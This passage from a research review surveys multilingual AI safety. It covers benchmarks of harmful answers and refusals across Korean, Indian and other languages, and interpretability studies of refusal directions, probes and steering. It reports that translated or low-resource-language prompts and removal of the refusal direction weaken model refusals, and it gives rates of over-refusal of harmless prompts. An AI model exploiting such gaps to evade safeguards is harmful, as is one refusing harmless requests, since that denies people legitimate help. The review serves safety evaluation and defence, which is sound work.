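- five open models: DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Llama 4, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3;
- four models from Korean developers: HyperCLOVA X, Kanana 2, K-EXAONE and Solar Open.

For each prompt, experts wrote up to seven yes-or-no questions about harmful details that an answer might contain. Each detail has a weight from 1 to 3 for its seriousness, and three judge models decided by majority whether it was present. An answer's harm score is

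100 × (total weight of details present) / (total weight of details listed),

and a refusal scores zero. If the listed details have weights of 1, 2 and 3 and the answer contains only the second, its score is 100 × 2/6 = 33. The average score is therefore not an unsafe-response rate. A model that always gives a third of the harmful detail gets the same average as one that gives all of it a third of the time.

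If S is a model's average harm score, the two effects are

language effect = S(English) − S(Korean)

setting effect = ½[S(English, US) − S(English, Korea) + S(Korean, US) − S(Korean, Korea)].

Positive values mean that answers were less harmful in Korean or with a Korean setting. Lee and colleagues had expected a Korean setting to make answers more harmful, but both effects went the other way. The language effect averaged about 10 points and the setting effect about 4. (The paper defines the setting effect as above, but elsewhere describes it as a comparison within English only.)

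On the tasks without a national setting, 12 of the 14 models scored lower in Korean than in English. The exceptions were Qwen3 and Gemini 3 Pro, and Mistral Large 3 had the largest fall, 28 points. In English, all 14 models scored lower with the Korean setting, and in Korean, 11 did. The language effect comes from the 565 tasks without a setting and the setting effect from the other 670, so the sizes of the two effects can be compared only approximately.

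Switching to Korean lowered two models' scores less in the Korean setting than in the American one. The difference was 7.7 points for K-EXAONE and 7.0 points for Kanana 2. No other model showed a clear difference after Lee and colleagues corrected for 14 comparisons. The Korean language and Korean names may act as overlapping signals of risk, so that the second adds less once the first is present.

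### Why Korean prompts produced less harm

Many of the prompts disguise their purpose, and their writers had refined them in English against American models. Translation may have made them less effective just by spoiling that wording. Prompts chosen because they work well in English are likely to work less well after almost any change. Testing English paraphrases would show how much of the drop has nothing to do with Korean.

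To test this explanation, Lee and colleagues reduced every task to a plain request of one or two sentences. The models answered only 9.6% of these on average, and the difference between English and Korean shrank to 0.9 percentage points. The five closed models answered 4.5 points fewer requests in Korean than in English, while the five open models answered 6.0 points more, so the two groups largely cancel out in the average. HyperCLOVA X and Kanana 2 answered 15.0 and 7.1 points fewer in Korean, and the other two Korean models answered about as many in both languages.

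For the open models, then, the apparent safety of Korean depended on the elaborate prompts, and plain requests produced the usual language gap. The closed models were more cautious in Korean either way. Their refusals show that this caution was not very selective:

| Version | Harmful prompts refused, closed models | Harmful prompts refused, open models | Harmless prompts refused, closed models | Harmless prompts refused, open models |
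|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, original setting or none | 61.2% | 23.2% | 7.0% | 4.6% |
| Korean, original setting or none | 65.9% | 26.5% | 11.3% | 5.9% |
| English, Korean setting | 63.7% | 25.4% | 10.9% | 6.7% |
| Korean, Korean setting | 68.2% | 29.2% | 14.7% | 7.9% |

The first two rows cover all the tasks and the last two cover only those with a national setting, so only comparisons within each pair are fair. In the first pair, switching to Korean raised the closed models' refusals by 4.7 points for harmful prompts and 4.3 points for harmless ones. The similar increases suggest that the models became more likely to refuse in general, not better at recognising harm.

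Refusals explain only part of the difference, because 12 of the 14 models gave less harmful detail in Korean even when they did not refuse. The judges may have missed some of the harmful detail in Korean, since the best panel scored 0.88 for the original English prompts and 0.81 for the Korean translations on an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect. But people who graded a sample of 97 tasks also found less harm in Korean for all five models they checked, although the difference was statistically significant for only two.

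### Which harms survive translation

Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked in *Lost in Translation?* whether some kinds of harmful request survive translation better than others. Their test, CompositeHarm, has 280 English prompts from two sources. Half are adversarial prompts, many of which depend on particular wording. The other half describe real-world harms such as fraud or hate speech, where meaning matters more than wording. A translation program translated the prompts into Hindi, Marathi, Assamese, Gujarati and Kannada, and students fluent in those languages corrected the translations. The translated prompts kept their original settings.

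The table shows averages for three open models: GPT-OSS 20B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 32B. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Language | Refused | Harmful answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3% | 4.7% | 56.0% |
| Hindi | 43.8% | 6.1% | 50.1% |
| Marathi | 40.7% | 10.4% | 48.9% |
| Assamese | 29.9% | 10.2% | 59.9% |
| Gujarati | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.0% |
| Kannada | 21.4% | 21.1% | 57.5% |

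Between English and Gujarati, refusals fell by 17.3 points and harmful answers rose by the same amount. In Somali, by contrast, confused answers replaced most of the lost refusals. Much of the rise in harmful answers came from Llama, which gave them to more than 45% of prompts in Gujarati and Kannada.

Shukla and colleagues report that harmful answers rose steeply for the adversarial prompts and more moderately for the prompts about real-world harms. They conclude that models recognise a concept such as fraud across languages better than they recognise suspicious wording. This is plausible, but they give no separate rates for the two kinds of prompt. They also note that the real-world prompts mostly produced irrelevant or invented answers and contributed little to the rates of harmful answers. Those prompts come from a test for models that also receive images, so some may have made little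 sense as text alone. If so, the smaller rise would be weak evidence about which harms models still recognise after translation.

Two other claims in the paper are doubtful. One is that a much smaller share of answers were neither refusals nor harmful in English, but the table shows the same share for English and Gujarati. The other, that refusals fell by more than half in the Indian languages, relies on an English refusal rate of 82.7% from another study. Refusals were slightly more common in Hindi and Marathi than in the paper's own English results.

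Shukla and colleagues attribute the differences to how distant each language is from English. But the rate of harmful answers was more than three times as high in Gujarati as in Hindi, although the two languages are closely related.

### Harms specific to one country

Translating American prompts can't produce prompts about harms that the originals don't cover, such as *jeonse* fraud in South Korea. Many tenants there pay their landlord a large deposit, called *jeonse*, instead of monthly rent, and some criminals specialise in stealing these deposits.

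*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses separate prompts for ten countries: the United States, France, Germany, Spain, South Korea, Japan, India, Indonesia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Language models drafted the prompts in one main language per country, and two native speakers from each country helped select them. Each country has 450 harmful prompts on 50 kinds of harm, half of them common to all ten countries and half specific to that country.

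The ten widely used models in the test gave unsafe answers to 44.2% of prompts about the common harms and 45.3% of those about the country-specific ones. The 1.1-point gap suggests that a local topic makes little difference by itself. It does not measure the effect of adaptation, because the prompts about common harms also had local details, such as bank names, and there were no literal translations to compare them with.

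Differences between countries were larger. The average unsafe-response rate was 34.5% for the United States, 42.2% for India, 52.8% for South Korea and 57.0% for the United Arab Emirates. Each country had its own prompts and only one language, so these figures combine the effects of language, country and prompt difficulty.

The rates are also much higher than they would be for ordinary harmful requests, because Choi and colleagues kept only prompts that had already produced an unsafe answer from one of three other models. Two of those models were from OpenAI and one was from Google, which may put those companies' models at a disadvantage. Partial or indirect help also counted as unsafe. Rates for individual models ranged from 2.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 98.8% for Mistral Large 3.

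The models also answered 500 general exam questions in each language, which gives some evidence on whether poor comprehension explains the differences. Models with higher scores tended to give fewer unsafe answers (a correlation of −0.47), but the correlation almost disappeared (−0.03) after Choi and colleagues removed the averages for each model and each language. A model that did unusually well on the exam in a particular language was therefore no safer in that language. However, all ten languages have a fair amount of text on the web, and average exam scores ranged only from 84% to 89%, so poor comprehension could still be a cause in languages such as Somali or Igbo.

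Comprehension mattered more for the 27 models built for particular countries. CroissantLLM, a small French-English model, gave unsafe answers to only 8.0% of the French prompts, but 62.9% of its answers were irrelevant or incoherent. Among the seven local models with unsafe-response rates below 35%, four gave more irrelevant or incoherent answers than proper refusals.

### Sensitivities hidden in everyday requests

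Some cultural mistakes involve no harmful request. In Türkiye, many people consider it disrespectful to throw bread away. In France, chrysanthemums are associated with death, so they make a poor thank-you present. In South Korea, writing people's names in red ink is a mistake. A good assistant would mention the problem and still help.

Choi and colleagues collected 20 such sensitivities for each country, including some that involve local laws. For each one, they prepared a short request in which the user was about to make the mistake, and five longer requests in which the same mistake was a minor detail. For example, someone planning an event in Türkiye might include throwing away leftover bread in a long list of tasks.

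The ten widely used models detected the problem in 83.2% of the short requests but only 49.9% of the longer ones. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 scored similarly on the short requests (84.9% and 83.9%), but on the longer ones GPT-5.4 scored 64.4% and Grok only 25.4%. Grok evidently had much of the relevant information but failed to apply it when the user's main question was about something else. A test with direct questions about a custom would miss this weakness. The two sets of requests also differed in length and framing, so the hidden detail may not explain the whole drop.

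In the longer requests, models identified 69.5% of American sensitivities, 38.5% of Turkish ones and 37.7% of Indian ones. To test whether language explained the differences, Choi and colleagues repeated the test in English for seven of the countries. The average was about 47.5% in both English and the local languages. Scores were 1.3 to 4.2 points higher in English for Türkiye, South Korea, India and Japan, and 0.9 to 6.3 points higher in the local language for Spain, France and Germany. English therefore closed at most about 4 points of the 32-point gap between India and the United States. Most of that gap probably reflects the models' knowledge of India or the difficulty of the Indian examples, rather than the use of Hindi.

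The split between European and other countries is less certain. If chance determined the three countries where the local language helped, they would be exactly the European ones in 1 of 35 cases. That is fairly unlikely, but it counts as evidence only if the researchers chose this grouping before seeing the results. They call the finding suggestive and propose, as an explanation, that much of the writing about non-European customs is in English.

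### Translated, adapted and native prompts together

*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines three kinds of prompt: translations of English prompts, culturally adapted versions, and native text from forums, social media and other local sources. The test has about 45,000 entries in 12 languages, including English, Arabic, Hungarian, Bengali and Malay. It could be used to compare the effects of the three kinds of prompt, but the published results do not separate them.

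The adapted prompts were difficult to produce. In a sample of 500 per language, 71% of a language model's first attempts in Bengali and 36% in Malay contained errors. After a model assessed and revised the texts and people corrected them, the rates fell to 12% and 3%.

Adaptation may also have made some prompts more harmful. Ning and colleagues told translators to change names, currencies, addresses and idioms, and allowed them to make a prompt more harmful but never less. If some adapted prompts are more harmful than the English originals, models may appear less safe in the other language even if they would respond the same way to equally harmful requests in both.

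Nine models received a vulnerability score, which combines a multiple-choice test of whether the model recognises harmful prompts with its rate of unsafe answers. A lower score means a safer model. The paper describes most models as much safer in English, but only four of the nine had their lowest score in English. GPT-4o scored 15.6 in English, 16.2 in Czech and 30.5 in Hungarian. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.0 in English, 5.9 in Thai and 28.3 in Hungarian.

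Ning and colleagues also measured over-sensitivity to harmless prompts, averaging how often a model labels them unsafe and how often it refuses them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was over-sensitive in Arabic and Thai, two of the languages in which it scored safer than in English. Part of its apparent safety was general caution, as with the closed models in Korean. Ning and colleagues suggest that the model had seen too few borderline examples in these languages during training.

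### What each kind of prompt can show

Literal translations are easy to compare with the English prompts, but they often sound unnatural. Prompts originally written in the other language avoid this problem but have no matched English versions. Culturally adapted prompts are a compromise, and they are most informative when the same request has also been translated literally.

| Kind of prompt | What stays the same | What may differ unnoticed | Question it can answer |
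|---|---|---|---|
| Literal translation | Request and setting | How natural or threatening the wording sounds | Does the model treat this request differently in another language? |
| Adapted version | General purpose of the request | Seriousness, and how well the model knows the new names | Does a local setting change the answer? |
| Native prompt | Broad category of harm | Topic, wording and seriousness | How often does the model fail on what people there actually write? |

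Native prompts are not necessarily representative. Ning and colleagues used guard models to select harmful text from the web, and a guard model that is weak in Malay would probably select obvious insults and miss subtle ones. However, Ning and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models responded more toxically to native text than to translated text, so relying on translations alone may understate the risk.

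The studies disagree about Korean. Lee and colleagues found less harm in Korean and in Korean settings. But they cite another recent study, *CAGE*, in which prompts adapted to Korea produced more unsafe answers than direct translations. They suggest the results differ because of the subjects, the scoring and the use of language models to write the adapted prompts. In the joint government test, attempts to override a model's instructions also succeeded more often in Korean than in English.

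The language in which the prompts were refined may explain part of this. Lee and colleagues started with prompts that people had refined in English, whereas Choi and colleagues refined their South Korean prompts in Korean and their American ones in English. Without this advantage for English, the unsafe-response rate was 18 points higher for the South Korean prompts than for the American ones. The two sets of prompts were not matched, so this is only weak evidence that models are less safe in Korean.

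The results also conflict for prompts that depend on their wording, which lost much of their effect in Korean but became more effective in Gujarati and Kannada. However, the prompts' effectiveness in English was very different in the two studies. Lee and colleagues used prompts that already worked well in English, while the models tested by Shukla and colleagues gave harmful answers to only 4.7% of the English prompts, so there was little room for that rate to fall in another language.

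The setting had a fairly small effect on harmful answers. It changed the harm score by about 4 points in the Korean experiment, the only one of the four that varied language and setting separately. The country seems to matter much more when a model has to account for a local custom that the user has not mentioned.

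## Measurements inside the models

When a model answers a harmful request, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. Researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers that represent the text inside the model, to tell which happened.

### How well concepts line up

An early comparison of activations across languages dealt with single words. Peng and Søgaard (2024), in *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs*, collected 4,397 concepts that have a noun in each of seven languages: English, French, Romanian, Basque, Finnish, Japanese and Thai. They recorded the activations for each noun in several open models. Then they used 3,000 of the concepts to find the rotation W that makes

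‖WX − Y‖

as small as possible, where X holds the activations for one language and Y those for English. If a rotation fits well, the concepts have much the same positions relative to one another in both languages.

They tested the rotation on the other concepts by checking whether the closest English noun was the right one. With Llama 2 13B, the closest noun was right for 63.5% of abstract French nouns (such as the word for "happiness") and 50.1% of physical ones (such as the word for "vehicle"). Accuracy was higher for abstract nouns in all 24 combinations of model and language compared. French and Romanian generally lined up with English better than the other four languages did.

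Peng and Søgaard attribute the advantage of abstract nouns to frequency, since these nouns were on average 3.6 times as common in the English Wikipedia. Ambiguity can't explain it, because the abstract nouns had more senses. Neither study tested whether this advantage explains the high values of τ that Zhang and colleagues found for physical crimes. Rare words would be a simpler explanation for those values than anything about physical concepts.

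### Reading and strengthening the refusal direction

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property of a text, such as its language or whether it is harmful, from a model's activations. If the probe works on new texts, the activations contain that information, but the model does not necessarily use it.

The refusal direction gives a particularly simple probe. Its basic form is the difference between two averages,

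r = μ(refused) − μ(answered),

where μ is the mean activation over a set of requests. Dividing r by its length gives a direction r̂ of length 1. The projection of a new request with activation x is

s = x · r̂,

which measures how far the request lies along the direction.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose that the average is (5, 6) for refused requests and (2, 2) for answered ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The two averages have projections of 7.8 and 2.8, and the point halfway between them is 5.3. A harmful request in another language has the activation (4, 3), so its projection is

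4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8.

This projection is below the English threshold of 5.3, so the request looks more like one the model answers. A harmless request in the same language, with the activation (1, 1), has a projection of 1.4. The direction still separates the two requests, but the English threshold is too high for this language.

Researchers strengthen the direction by adding a multiple of r̂ to the activations while the model runs. Adding 2r̂ turns (4, 3) into (5.2, 4.6) and raises the projection to 6.8, which is above the threshold. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that models refuse even harmless requests after this change. The direction therefore affects what the model does, but more refusals don't show that the model recognises harm better.

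Most studies compare harmful requests with harmless ones instead of refused requests with answered ones. In English this matters little, because models refuse nearly all the harmful requests and answer nearly all the harmless ones. But if a model answers most harmful requests in Tajik, the difference between harmful and harmless Tajik requests is a poor measure of refusal.

### One direction for many languages

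Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether languages share a refusal direction. They built a dataset, PolyRefuse, by translating English requests into 13 languages with Google Translate. Removing a direction calculated in English, German, Chinese or Thai greatly weakened refusal in the other languages too. They concluded that the direction is universal among languages in which a model refuses reliably.

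A shared direction does not guarantee equal refusal rates. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful and harmless requests are harder to tell apart outside English. They compared directions by their cosine,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. It ignores length. In the two-number example, a language with a difference of (0.6, 0.8) instead of (3, 4) would have a cosine of 1 with English, but its harmful requests would stand out only a fifth as much.

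Ivanova (2026) points out in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* that Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that test. In October 2026 she repeated the method on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language with about 1.1 million native speakers in Russia.

| Language | Harmful requests answered | Answered after adding the English direction | Separation of harmful and harmless requests |
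|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | – | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

The last column is the silhouette score, the average over all requests of

(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is a request's mean distance from others of its own kind and b is its mean distance from the other kind. A score near 1 means two distinct groups, and a score near 0 means that they overlap.

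Separation was poor in the three languages with the fewest refusals, as Wang and colleagues' explanation predicts. The two rankings do not match exactly, since Bashkir had the lowest separation but Tajik had the highest share of answered requests. A request counted as "answered" if a guard model did not find a refusal, so the figures may include confused or useless answers, as they did in Somali.

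Adding the English direction almost eliminated the failures in Belarusian but left more than 40% in Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova doesn't report how it affected responses to harmless requests in these languages, so some of the new refusals may have been indiscriminate.

Directions calculated from Bashkir or Tajik requests had no reliable effect on refusals, even in the same language. The model rarely refuses in these languages, so the directions probably contain little information about refusal. The directions may also appear at different depths. At layer 30, where Ivanova measured them, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one, but the two were closer at about layers 35 to 40. The Tajik direction matched the English one best at around layers 20 to 25.

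Translation errors could also have lowered the separation scores. If a translation program turns a harmful request into nonsense, the activation may look harmless because the text is harmless. Ivanova checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, but she is not a native speaker of any of the three new languages. She was least confident about Bashkir, which had the lowest separation.

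### Harm that a model registers but does not act on

In a June 2026 study, Aziz and colleagues disagree that weak separation is the main problem. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and calculated a single direction from the ten languages with the most text. They tested how well this direction separated harmful from harmless requests in the other languages, including Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

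Aziz and colleagues measured the AUC, which here is the probability that a random harmful request has a higher projection than a random harmless one. They report values above 0.85 for most languages, and even the lowest values were far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Some of the high values came from languages in which the model seldom refused.

Harmful requests had lower projections in low-resource languages, as in the two-number example. These were still mostly higher than the projections of harmless requests, but often below the range in which models refuse. Adding the direction restored some refusals, and low-resource languages needed more of it.

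Aziz and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the activations and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. During the test, they strengthened the direction only for requests that the classifier marked as harmful. The refusal rate in these languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful requests, but only from 9.8% to 12.7% for harmless ones. This selective improvement would be impossible if the activations held no information about harm. For Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, most of the gain appeared even without examples from the low-resource language.

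The harmful requests that the models still did not refuse fall into two groups:

| Model | Classifier missed the harm | Direction added, but still no refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.2% | 67.8% |

Qwen's results support the idea of a failure to act, but its Amharic may also have been too poor to write a refusal, which would have little to do with safety training. The judge counted garbled and irrelevant answers as non-refusals. Before any changes, Qwen refused only 4.4% of harmful requests in Amharic and 5.4% of harmless ones. It also scored 26.2% on Amharic exam questions with four options, where guessing gives 25%.

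It is also unclear what the direction detects. The harmless requests in PolyRefuse are ordinary instructions, usually on quite different subjects from the harmful ones, so a model could separate the two groups by recognising a few alarming words, such as the word for "bomb", without understanding what the user wants. A high AUC would then be weak evidence that the model had understood the request.

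Google Translate alone is unlikely to have produced the separation. The best classifier for Gemma averaged 93% accuracy over the harmful and harmless requests in a test with MultiJail, which native speakers translated. It reached 90% with IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts in Indonesian and related languages that includes local subjects such as regional separatism. But the harmless requests in both tests again came from PolyRefuse or translations of it.

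The region-specific prompts in IndoSafety gave a similar result to the translated ones. The classifiers missed only 2.4% to 3.3% of them. But Llama did not refuse in 49.8% of cases, even after the classifier had detected the harm and Aziz and colleagues had added the direction. Qwen did not refuse in 39.4% of such cases, and Gemma in 8.2%. If the classifiers were detecting harm and not just unusual subjects, the models failed on many local requests for reasons other than unfamiliarity with the culture.

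### Requests that do not reach the English direction

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (August 2026), Oppong, Sahil and colleagues studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English requests and then wrote culturally adapted versions. The main comparison covered three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each.

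Oppong and colleagues calculated the difference between harmful and harmless requests in each language and measured how much of the English difference it contained:

retained share = 100 × (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English).

If the English difference is (3, 4) and the other language's is (3, 2), the retained share is 100 × 17/25 = 68%. If the other language's difference is (4, −3), the share is zero, although harmful and harmless requests are as far apart in that language as in English.

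For the literal translations, the results at layer 16 were:

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

A negative value means that harmful requests lay, on average, slightly closer to the harmless end of the English direction than harmless requests did. Swahili in Llama was the only combination above 10%. The native speakers who read the answers also found that Llama refused somewhat better in Swahili than in the other three languages.

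Cultural adaptation hardly changed these results. The retained share was lower for the adapted version in 10 of the 12 combinations, but never by more than 3.2 points. This is consistent with the small effect of a Korean setting in the experiment by Lee and colleagues.

The literal and adapted versions were also very similar, with cosines from 0.95 to 0.996. Oppong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models represent the concepts but do not connect them to refusal. However, each cosine compares two differences that subtract the same average for harmless requests. Anything that distinguishes those harmless requests from the harmful ones, such as subject or length, affects both differences in the same way and raises the cosine. The high values therefore don't prove that the models understood the harm.

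Oppong and colleagues also estimated the probability that a model would produce one of a list of standard refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or its Swahili equivalent. The probability averaged about 1%, and they infer that the models fail to begin a refusal more than 98% of the time. The true failure rate is probably much lower, because a model can refuse in words that are not on the list. In Swahili, the average probability was 0.2%, but Aziz and colleagues found that Llama refused 38.6% of harmful Swahili requests and Qwen 22.9%. The two studies used different requests, but this can hardly explain so large a difference.

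### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies agree on more than their titles suggest. Oppong and colleagues describe a fluent Swahili answer in which Mistral complied with a harmful request, and they attribute this to the model failing to act on what it had understood. The studies disagree about whether harmful requests in Swahili or Amharic lie along the same direction inside the model as those in English.

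Some of the disagreement between the two studies comes from their measures. AUC depends on whether harmful requests rank above harmless ones, while the retained share depends on how far apart they are. Suppose the average harmful and harmless requests are 5 units apart in English and 0.4 units apart in Twi, so the retained share is only 8%. If individual Twi requests typically vary by 0.1 units around their averages, nearly every harmful request still ranks above nearly every harmless one, and the AUC is close to 1. Both studies would then be right, because the activations would contain a clear signal of harm that was too weak to produce a refusal.

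This can't easily explain the negative values. If harmful requests have lower projections than harmless ones on average, the AUC should normally be below 0.5. Yet Aziz and colleagues found AUCs well above 0.5 for Amharic and Swahili in Llama and Qwen models of about the same size.

The studies used different harmless requests, and Aziz and colleagues calculated their direction from ten languages instead of English alone. They also measured Llama at layer 10 instead of layer 16. Ivanova's results for Bashkir and Tajik suggest that the choice of layer can matter a lot. A fair comparison would apply both measures to the same requests at the same layers.

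Both directions come from harmful and harmless requests, so strictly speaking both measure harm detection rather than refusal. Aziz and colleagues tested whether detecting harm leads to refusal by strengthening the direction and counting refusals. Oppong and colleagues did not intervene in the models and describe their evidence as correlational.

### Detecting harm and producing a refusal

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) measured the two steps separately in Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major Indian languages. In this mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

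Kompella and Mahajan calculated a harm direction from 100 harmful requests and 100 closely matched harmless ones in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. They calculated a separate refusal direction from refused and answered requests, using the activations at the point where the model gave its verdict.

The harm direction was nearly the same in all six languages at layer 11, in the middle of the model. The cosine similarity averaged 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages. A probe identified the language of a request 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at the last layer. This fits the pattern Harrasse and colleagues found, in which a largely shared stage comes between two language-specific ones. The English harm direction was about 1.5 times as long as the others, so harmful requests stood out more in English.

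The refusal direction was almost at right angles to the harm direction, with a cosine no larger than 0.10 at any layer. It was small in the early layers and largest in the last one. A model could therefore detect harm equally well in two languages and still refuse less often in one of them.

The two steps are nevertheless connected. Strengthening the harm direction at layer 10 for a single step had no effect at the output. When Kompella and Mahajan did so for every token the model wrote, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests in the Indian languages that it had previously answered (95% interval 50% to 78%). The same change made it refuse only 4% of harmless requests, and a random direction of the same size made it refuse only about 13% of the harmful ones. Refusal thus seems to develop while the model writes, and the detection of harm helps to cause it.

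The experts involved also differed between languages. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose activity was most closely related to harm. English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language at layer 11, but only zero to two at the last layer. They suggest that this may be why refusal fails in some languages even though detection is shared. It could also limit the effect of training aimed at the shared pathways, since a model still has to turn the shared signal into a refusal in the user's language.

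Weakening a single last-layer component that worked against refusal made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, with little loss of fluency. Amplifying the experts that produced refusals damaged the text much more. The model therefore did not need to learn a new concept of harm to refuse these requests, at least in languages its developers had trained it for.

Other models may work differently. Sarvam-30B did most of its written reasoning in English even when it answered in an Indian language, which may have made it handle requests more similarly across languages. Kompella and Mahajan repeated some measurements on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which answered 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English. It showed the same loss of shared experts towards the output. But the version they used does not write out its reasoning first, so they could not use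 it to confirm how refusal develops during a long answer.

### Where detection itself begins to fail

The Indian languages in Sarvam-30B are far better supported than Twi or Guaraní are in most models. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) compared the activations of three open models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, in 18 languages with widely varying amounts of text. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one that differed only in the harmful phrase, so a probe could not succeed just by recognising a different subject or sentence structure.

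In Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, probes generally still detected harm, with AUCs of at least 0.85, even where the models often answered harmful requests. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the models had encoded the harm but that the signal was too weak to reach the threshold for refusal. This agrees with Aziz and colleagues.

The results were worse in the group of languages with the least text: Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese. In the later layers, probes for Yoruba and Zulu performed close to chance. The silhouette scores for Guaraní were near zero or negative throughout all three models, so harmful and harmless requests overlapped almost completely. Adding more of the refusal direction can't reliably fix this, because the model would have no good way to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

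Ifebi and colleagues also compared the set of directions that probes used to detect harm in each language with the English set. They measured the first principal angle, which is the smallest angle between a direction in one set and a direction in the other. It was about 40° to 65° for the languages with the most text and 85° to 90° for those with the least. At 90°, every direction in one set is perpendicular to every direction in the other.

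These angles probably exaggerate the differences. A probe has thousands of numbers to fit and only 770 requests per language, so two probes can work equally well and still use rather different directions. The requests also all came from Google Translate. If it mistranslated the one phrase that made a request harmful, the harmful and harmless versions might mean the same thing, and no model could then tell them apart. The risk is presumably greatest in languages such as Guaraní, so translation errors may explain some of the apparent failure to detect harm.

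The choice of harmless requests may explain why Aziz and colleagues found a clear harm signal in Yoruba while Ifebi and colleagues found almost none in the later layers. The two studies had two models in common. A request for a weapon is easier to distinguish from a request for a recipe than from a harmless request with nearly the same wording. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) also reports that representations of harm get worse as language resources decrease when the harmless requests are hard to distinguish from harmful ones.

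The two readings may therefore apply to different languages. A model may detect harm in Hindi but fail to act on it, and may fail to detect much of the harm in Guaraní. Swahili doesn't clearly fit into either group. Ifebi and colleagues found much weaker separation in Swahili than in Turkish, Indonesian or Hindi, but Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful Swahili requests in the tests by Aziz and colleagues.

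### Limits of the measurements

All these studies used open models because researchers needed access to the activations. Most of the models tested for refusal in several languages had between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Larger commercial models may represent Yoruba or Amharic much better, but outside researchers can't check their activations. The studies also covered only about 15 languages that have little available text, often using machine translations that no native speaker had checked.

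Probes, cosine similarities and separation scores show only correlation. Adding a direction to the model's activations gives better evidence of causation, but it can push them beyond their normal range, and the model may then refuse for reasons that would not arise in ordinary use.

A single direction is also a simplification, as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) argues. If a model uses several directions, it may still detect harm along another when the score on the English one is low. Splitting words into many tokens may also distort the measurements. Oppong and colleagues suspect that this happened in Amharic, where models sometimes produced corrupted script, and that it happened before the stage at which the models might recognise harm.

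## Reports on systems in public use

News reports and audits, unlike the measurements of activations, cover commercial products that millions of people use. They can show that a failure reaches users, but seldom show how common it is or why it happened.

Frequency is hard to judge because reporters only hear about the errors that somebody notices. Suppose that people use a translation system N times, that it makes a serious error in a share p of those uses, and that somebody publicises a share r of the errors. The expected number of published cases is

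N × p × r.

The number of published errors does not show how often a system makes them. Suppose a system produces 10 million translations. If 1 translation in 1,000 is wrong and 1 error in 10,000 is publicised, we would expect one published case. We would also expect one if 1 translation in 10 is wrong and 1 error in a million is publicised. Errors are probably least likely to be publicised in languages with few speakers and few journalists, so a lack of reports from those languages is not evidence that the system works well in them.

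In an audit, outsiders send a planned set of requests to a product and count the results. This gives a rate, but only for the requests the auditors chose, often because they expected problems. Auditors also can't see the instructions, filters and search tools around the model, any of which may have caused a difference between languages.

### Medical translations into Tigrinya and Amharic

In 2026, the news site Rest of World described machine translation errors in Tigrinya, a language with about 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Smallpox had become syphilis, gonorrhoea had become diabetes, and "intravenous antibiotics" had become "intravenous insecticides". A blog post, *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes*, quoted the passage, and Digital Trends summarised the article as a warning about chatbots. According to *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda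 Cannot See African Harms*, published by Tech Policy Press, the preliminary report of a United Nations scientific panel on AI also mentions the insecticides error.

These accounts probably all go back to one experiment, so they should count as one piece of evidence. *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025) tested Google Translate, not a chatbot. The researchers used it to translate 500 English sentences into Tigrinya and 500 into Amharic, another Ethiopian language. Half the sentences came from World Health Organization documents and half from a Boston hospital's discharge notes. A native speaker of each language rated the translations, and a doctor who speaks both checked the ratings.

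Some terms came out wrong again and again:

| English term | Language | Meaning of the translation |
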